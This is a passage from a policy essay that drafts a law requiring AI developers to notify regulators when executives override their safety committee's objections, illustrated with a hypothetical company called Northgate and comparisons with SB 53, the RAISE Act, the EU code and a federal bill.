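By the day of release, Northgate would also have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It could not legally make a materially misleading statement about the risk. If it wrote that its safety committee had reviewed the model but omitted that the committee had refused approval, California's attorney general might well call that misleading. Northgate could avoid the problem by not mentioning the committee.

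The filter fault may not count as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits the term to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that meets this threshold counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Northgate's model helps a person break into a network, so that person is directing the attack.

Incident reports under SB 53 would not fill the gap. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if a thief used the model to break into a hospital's network in August, Northgate might have nothing to report unless somebody was hurt.

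A safety employee at Northgate could go to the attorney general herself, and SB 53 would protect her from retaliation if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the Act or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees, so it would probably not help a committee member who was only a part-time director. Northgate must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, but it has to share them with its directors only once a quarter.

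New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes it as much like SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. A more detailed framework might say more about a safety committee's role, but the shorter reporting deadline does not matter if an override leads to no incident. Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, does not appear to require notice of overrides either.

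The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does more to protect internal disagreement. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that sign it must let staff challenge decisions about risk, must keep risk managers independent and must not punish anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities. Signatories have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Kodama and Chen don't list a duty to report when managers reject a challenge.

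The White House accord of September 2026 provides for a board committee and an outside auditor, so directors and at least one outsider could learn of a safety objection. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that did not disclose an override would not be breaking the law.

### The gap between OpenAI's two frameworks

Critics think OpenAI shows how little a published framework can commit a company to. In their reading, the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's role, so managers could overrule the group without breaching it. Not For Private Gain found three other differences from the older Preparedness Framework:

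- The older document commits OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical capability. The newer one does not.
- The older document provides for outside evaluation and stress tests, while the newer one says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer one mostly covers models it releases.

SB 53 forbids false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not safely claim that the group had approved a model the group had rejected. But OpenAI could still overrule the group without disclosing it.

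The duty to notify has to come from the statute. Copying the older framework into the newer one would not solve the problem, because the older one also lets OpenAI's leadership reject the group's advice. An override would still be permitted, so there would be no breach to report.

### What the federal bill would add

The nearest thing to an override notice in American AI policy is in a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, an outside organisation that judges whether their safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The rest would go as follows:

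1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a response that includes this opinion.

A developer that rejected outside advice would therefore have to reveal it, and the department would learn what an expert thought of the decision. But the department would learn of an internal committee's objection only if the verifier included it. The developer could also release the model while this exchange was under way.

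The bill also requires an annual audit that describes any material deviation from the company's framework and the reason for it. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule the committee, an override is not a deviation. If it doesn't, the auditor might still report the override almost a year after it happens.

As introduced, the bill could stop a state from requiring override notices. It would bar states from newly requiring developers to report events in a model's development or release that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm. A safety committee's refusal would often be such an event.

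That may change. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a bill that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her version would expand incident reporting. A requirement to give notice of overrides could go in the incident reporting part of the bill. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

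### Who must report, and what

The draft below could be a federal or a state law and would apply to the large developers that SB 53 covers. Each developer would have to name its safety committee in its published framework and submit every new model, significant change and new internal use to that committee. OpenAI would name both of its committees, and overruling either would require notice. A company like Meta, whose reviewers issued no separate verdict under its 2025 framework, would have to create a committee that issues one.

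> **1. Trigger.** A developer must file a notice if it decides to release or use a model against the committee's written objection, or in breach of a written condition. It must also file if it goes ahead before the committee has answered. An objection stands until the committee records new evidence that changed its answer. The committee may request a notice about any other advice the developer rejects.

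This wording lets officials establish most overrides from dated documents, without first deciding whether the model is dangerous. Companies will object that it covers too much, since a committee might oppose a release over a fault that could never cause a catastrophe. Limiting the duty to catastrophic risk would mean fewer notices, but Northgate's lawyers could then argue that the filter fault didn't qualify. Accepting some notices about minor faults seems better, because the developer can still go ahead after filing one.

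> 2. Filer. The developer files the notice, and its chief executive signs it, whoever made the decision.

A chief executive who signs the notice will find it harder to say later that someone else made the decision. He may not know about every override, but the register of conditions proposed earlier would give him a reason to keep track.

> 3. Backup filer. If the committee's chair has not received a copy of the notice by the deadline, she must send the committee's finding to the authority by the end of the next business day. This duty stays with whoever chaired the committee when it recorded the objection. If she has lost access to the finding, a short statement that it exists is enough.

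As with auditors, the chair only has to check whether a copy has arrived. The last sentence applies when the company has locked the chair out. The main objection is that people may refuse to chair a committee if they might have to report their employer.

Under the federal bill, an outside verifier with access to the company's records and protection from most lawsuits could share the burden. It could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not made the recommended fixes. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put objections in writing, but perhaps also to raise too many.

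### How long the developer must wait

> **4. Deadline.** The board has two business days to answer an objection. If it backs management or does not answer, the developer files the notice by the end of the next business day. The developer may not go ahead until one full business day after the authority and the chair have both received the notice. The authority may extend the wait to ten days if the developer plans to publish the model's weights or has left out the committee's finding. If the model is already in use, the notice is due one business day after the developer learns of the override.

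The simplest alternative is to require notice after release. Northgate would not have to delay the release, and its notice could describe how people were using the model. If Northgate runs the model on its own computers, it can still repair or withdraw it. But people could misuse the model within hours, and nobody can recall published weights. Withdrawal also gets harder as customers come to depend on the model, so officials who might have questioned a release beforehand may hesitate to undo it a week later.

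Without a hold, notice before release would be of very little use to the authority, because Northgate could file the notice and release the model five minutes later. A hold of one business day gives an official time to read the finding and ask about it.

A longer hold would allow more testing but cost more. In the earlier example, releasing three weeks early was worth $200 million to Northgate, or about $9.5 million a day. A ten-day hold would cost the company $95 million even if the chief executive was right, and would give it more reason to press the committee for a softer finding.

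Ten days would not be enough for a full evaluation. Kodama and Chen note that the EU code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. But the authority would already have the committee's finding and might need to repeat only one test.

The main objection to any hold is that delay can also be dangerous. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in Northgate's current model, an update that fixes most of it shouldn't have to wait while the committee and the board argue about the rest. The law could let the company release an urgent safety fix immediately and file the notice the same day.

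A drafter would also have to make the hold consistent with the federal bill, under which federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own emergency orders. Another federal law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the section on those orders. Without that reference, a company could challenge a ten-day extension in court.

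### What the notice contains and who sees it

> **5. Contents** The developer attaches to the notice the committee's full finding, the test results behind it and any dissent. It states whether it rejected the committee's advice or acted despite its veto, who made the decision and why. Thirty days after going ahead, it reports whether the fault the committee found remains.

If the notice includes the committee's original finding, the developer can't summarise a one-in-ten failure rate as "some remaining limitations", though it can still argue that the committee was wrong. Including the finding could create a security risk, because the test results may show how to defeat the model's safety filter. The developer could leave the working attack instructions out of the notice and let officials inspect them at its offices.

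> 6. Confidentiality. The authority does not release notices under public records laws, but may share them with specialists in other agencies. Every year it publishes the number of notices from each developer. It publishes a finding once the developer has fixed the fault.

SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law and allows the state to pass them to the federal government. Secrecy makes it easier for a company to report fully and frankly, but it also hides the risk from those outside the company who could be harmed, such as a hospital whose network the model might help a thief enter. The authority should therefore be able to warn likely targets without naming the company or describing the attack.

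Publishing a number for each company could also make an honest developer with a strict committee look worse than one that hides its disputes. SB 53's annual reports avoid this by combining the figures and leaving out names. With so few frontier developers, however, a combined total would reveal very little about any one developer's behavior.

### Protecting committee members

> 7. Removal. The developer must give the authority ten business days' notice, with reasons, before it removes or suspends a committee member, abolishes the committee or narrows its work. The affected member may send the authority her own account. She keeps her vote until the notice period ends, and any approval the committee gives without her during that period is invalid.

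Ten days is long enough to cover a typical dispute over a release, so dismissing an objector would not speed up the release. Companies will say the rule protects incompetent or disloyal members, but the exception proposed earlier for suspected leaks would still apply.

The clause also needs a quick remedy that does not require proof of irreparable harm, which the dismissed inspectors general had to show. Under SB 53, a whistleblower can get a temporary court order by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An override statute could adopt the same rules and extend them to directors. Drafters should not rely on the federal bill for this, because it has no whistleblower protections, although Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption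 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes some in the June draft from which the bill came.

### The reply and the penalty for silence

> 8. Reply. The authority replies to the developer and the chair by the end of the first full business day after a notice arrives. It names the official who read the notice, asks any questions and states whether it will extend the wait. Its decision not to act does not count as approval.

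Requiring the regulator to reply keeps the notice from being filed and ignored. A day should be enough for the reply, because the official only has to decide whether the company's explanation answers the committee's objection, not judge the whole model, and she can keep investigating after the release. She does need technical training, so a legislature that won't pay for such staff should not make companies wait for a reply.

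She would also need powers to deal with ordinary faults. The federal bill allows emergency orders only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, and a leaky filter would rarely pose such a risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes outside verification and welcomed the bill, asked for tools that would let the government push companies to close gaps earlier. One such tool would be an order to repair the filter by a fixed date.

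> 9. Penalty. A developer that does not file a notice pays up to $10 million for each day it uses the model without one. A manager who knowingly conceals an override, or pressures someone else to conceal it, is personally liable. A committee member is liable only if she deliberately withholds a recorded objection.

SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be 0.5% of what Northgate gains by releasing early. The $10 million daily penalty, taken from the federal bill's penalty for defying an emergency order, slightly exceeds Northgate's daily gain, and the total keeps growing while the override stays hidden. The main objection is that an honest mistake could ruin a smaller company. Courts could therefore set a much lower penalty for a developer that found its own error and reported it promptly.

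### A dispute from refusal to reply

Northgate still plans to release its model on Monday 1 June 2026, this time with the draft in force.

- Tuesday 26 May. The committee votes three to two against release until engineers have a better filter, which will take until 22 June. The chair records the finding, the test results and the two dissenting opinions, and sends them to the chief executive and the board.
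- Wednesday 27 May. The chief executive tells the directors that rivals already sell equally capable models. The chair answers that those models have working filters and Northgate's does not.
- Thursday 28 May. The directors hear both sides and vote for release. Northgate now has to file a notice.
- Friday 29 May. Northgate files at noon and sends the chair a copy, so she has nothing to file herself. An official who has tested similar filters reads the finding that afternoon.
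- Monday 1 June. Northgate has to wait for the whole of this business day. The official asks whether it compared its model with rivals' models while their filters were on, and how quickly it can cut off someone who gets past its own. She asks the chair whether limiting the release to known business customers would remove the danger. By evening she tells both that she will not extend the wait, because Northgate can withdraw the model if necessary, and that this is not an approval.

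Northgate can release the model on Tuesday 2 June, one day late. It would have avoided the delay by filing on Thursday, straight after the vote. It still has to answer the official's questions, and by 2 July it must report whether the filter has improved.

If the chair had not received a copy by Friday evening, she would have sent the finding to the authority on Monday. Northgate could not then have lawfully released the model until a full business day after filing its own notice.

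In this example, the authority learns from the notice about a disputed comparison with rivals' models before the public can use Northgate's, although the notice doesn't prevent the override. If Northgate never made a fair comparison, the official can order one while the model is new and few customers rely on it.

### The same dispute with management avoiding the trigger

Now suppose the chief executive wants to release the model on time without filing anything. On Tuesday 19 May his staff classify the release as a minor update that needs no review. The company must send the committee a list of every exempt change, so the chair sees the entry on Wednesday and insists on a review.

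On 26 May the committee refuses approval by three votes to two, as before. The next day the head of product meets two of the three objectors separately. She offers a quick patch and monthly monitoring, and mentions that their colleagues could lose their bonuses if the release is delayed. Engineers install the patch on Thursday. On Friday the committee votes four to one for release and records the patch as its new evidence. Northgate files no notice and releases the model on Monday 1 June.

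The committee's minutes appear to be in order, showing a concern, a response and a new vote, but the testers' log gives little evidence that the patch worked. Before the patch, 100 of 1,000 attempted attacks got past the filter. After it, 96 did. Even if the patch had done nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four.

An inspector who compared the log with the two findings in September would ask the members why they had treated the patch as an answer to the objection. She could interview them without managers present and ask who had met them on 27 May. If she concluded that the objection still stood, Northgate would have owed a notice since before the release, and the maximum penalty would have reached $920 million by 1 September.

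Northgate's lawyers would reply that the committee was entitled to change its mind and that monitoring was a real safeguard, and they might win. Courts should be slow to punish a company when its committee accepts weak evidence, because otherwise honest members will be afraid to reverse themselves. The case against Northgate would be much stronger if the inspector could also prove that managers had pressured the committee or known that the patch had failed.

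The log is useful only if managers can't secretly change it, so the statute should require the testers to record each test's date, method and result in a file that shows any later changes. Otherwise the head of product could ask for an easier test, and the filter would appear to have improved.

### A checklist after two years

Someone other than the authority should do the review, because it will partly judge how quickly the authority acts. For a federal law, the reviewer could be GAO, which would already report yearly on the market for verifiers under the federal bill. To have a baseline, the reviewer would need the internal register of objections and overrides from the year before the duty began.

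| What to check | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The share of committee objections that management overruled, compared with the baseline year | The same fault appears in notice after notice |
| Bypasses | Releases and changes in the company's records that have no committee finding | Exempt changes increase as notices decline |
| Changed findings | Refusals that became approvals, with test results from before and after | Approvals follow tests that show no clear improvement |
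| Departures of members | The share of objectors who left within a year, compared with members who had supported release | Objectors leave more often, or leave with agreements that restrict what they can say |
| Regulator response times | The time from each notice to a reply, and whether the reply dealt with the technical finding | Replies come late or use the same wording every time |

The reviewer should read the individual cases as well as the totals, since there may be only a handful of notices in two years. A single departure could be a coincidence, but if a member left three weeks after objecting to a model and her replacement approved it, the reviewer should interview both.

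Legislators are more likely to use the review's results if the law will expire without a vote. The June draft's transparency and audit requirements would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. If an override notice duty had the same limit, a review after two years would leave a year to correct it. If the review showed that objectors had been leaving, legislators could lengthen the notice period for removals. If it showed that the authority had regularly missed its one-day deadline, they would have to give the authority more staff or stop making companies wait for a reply.
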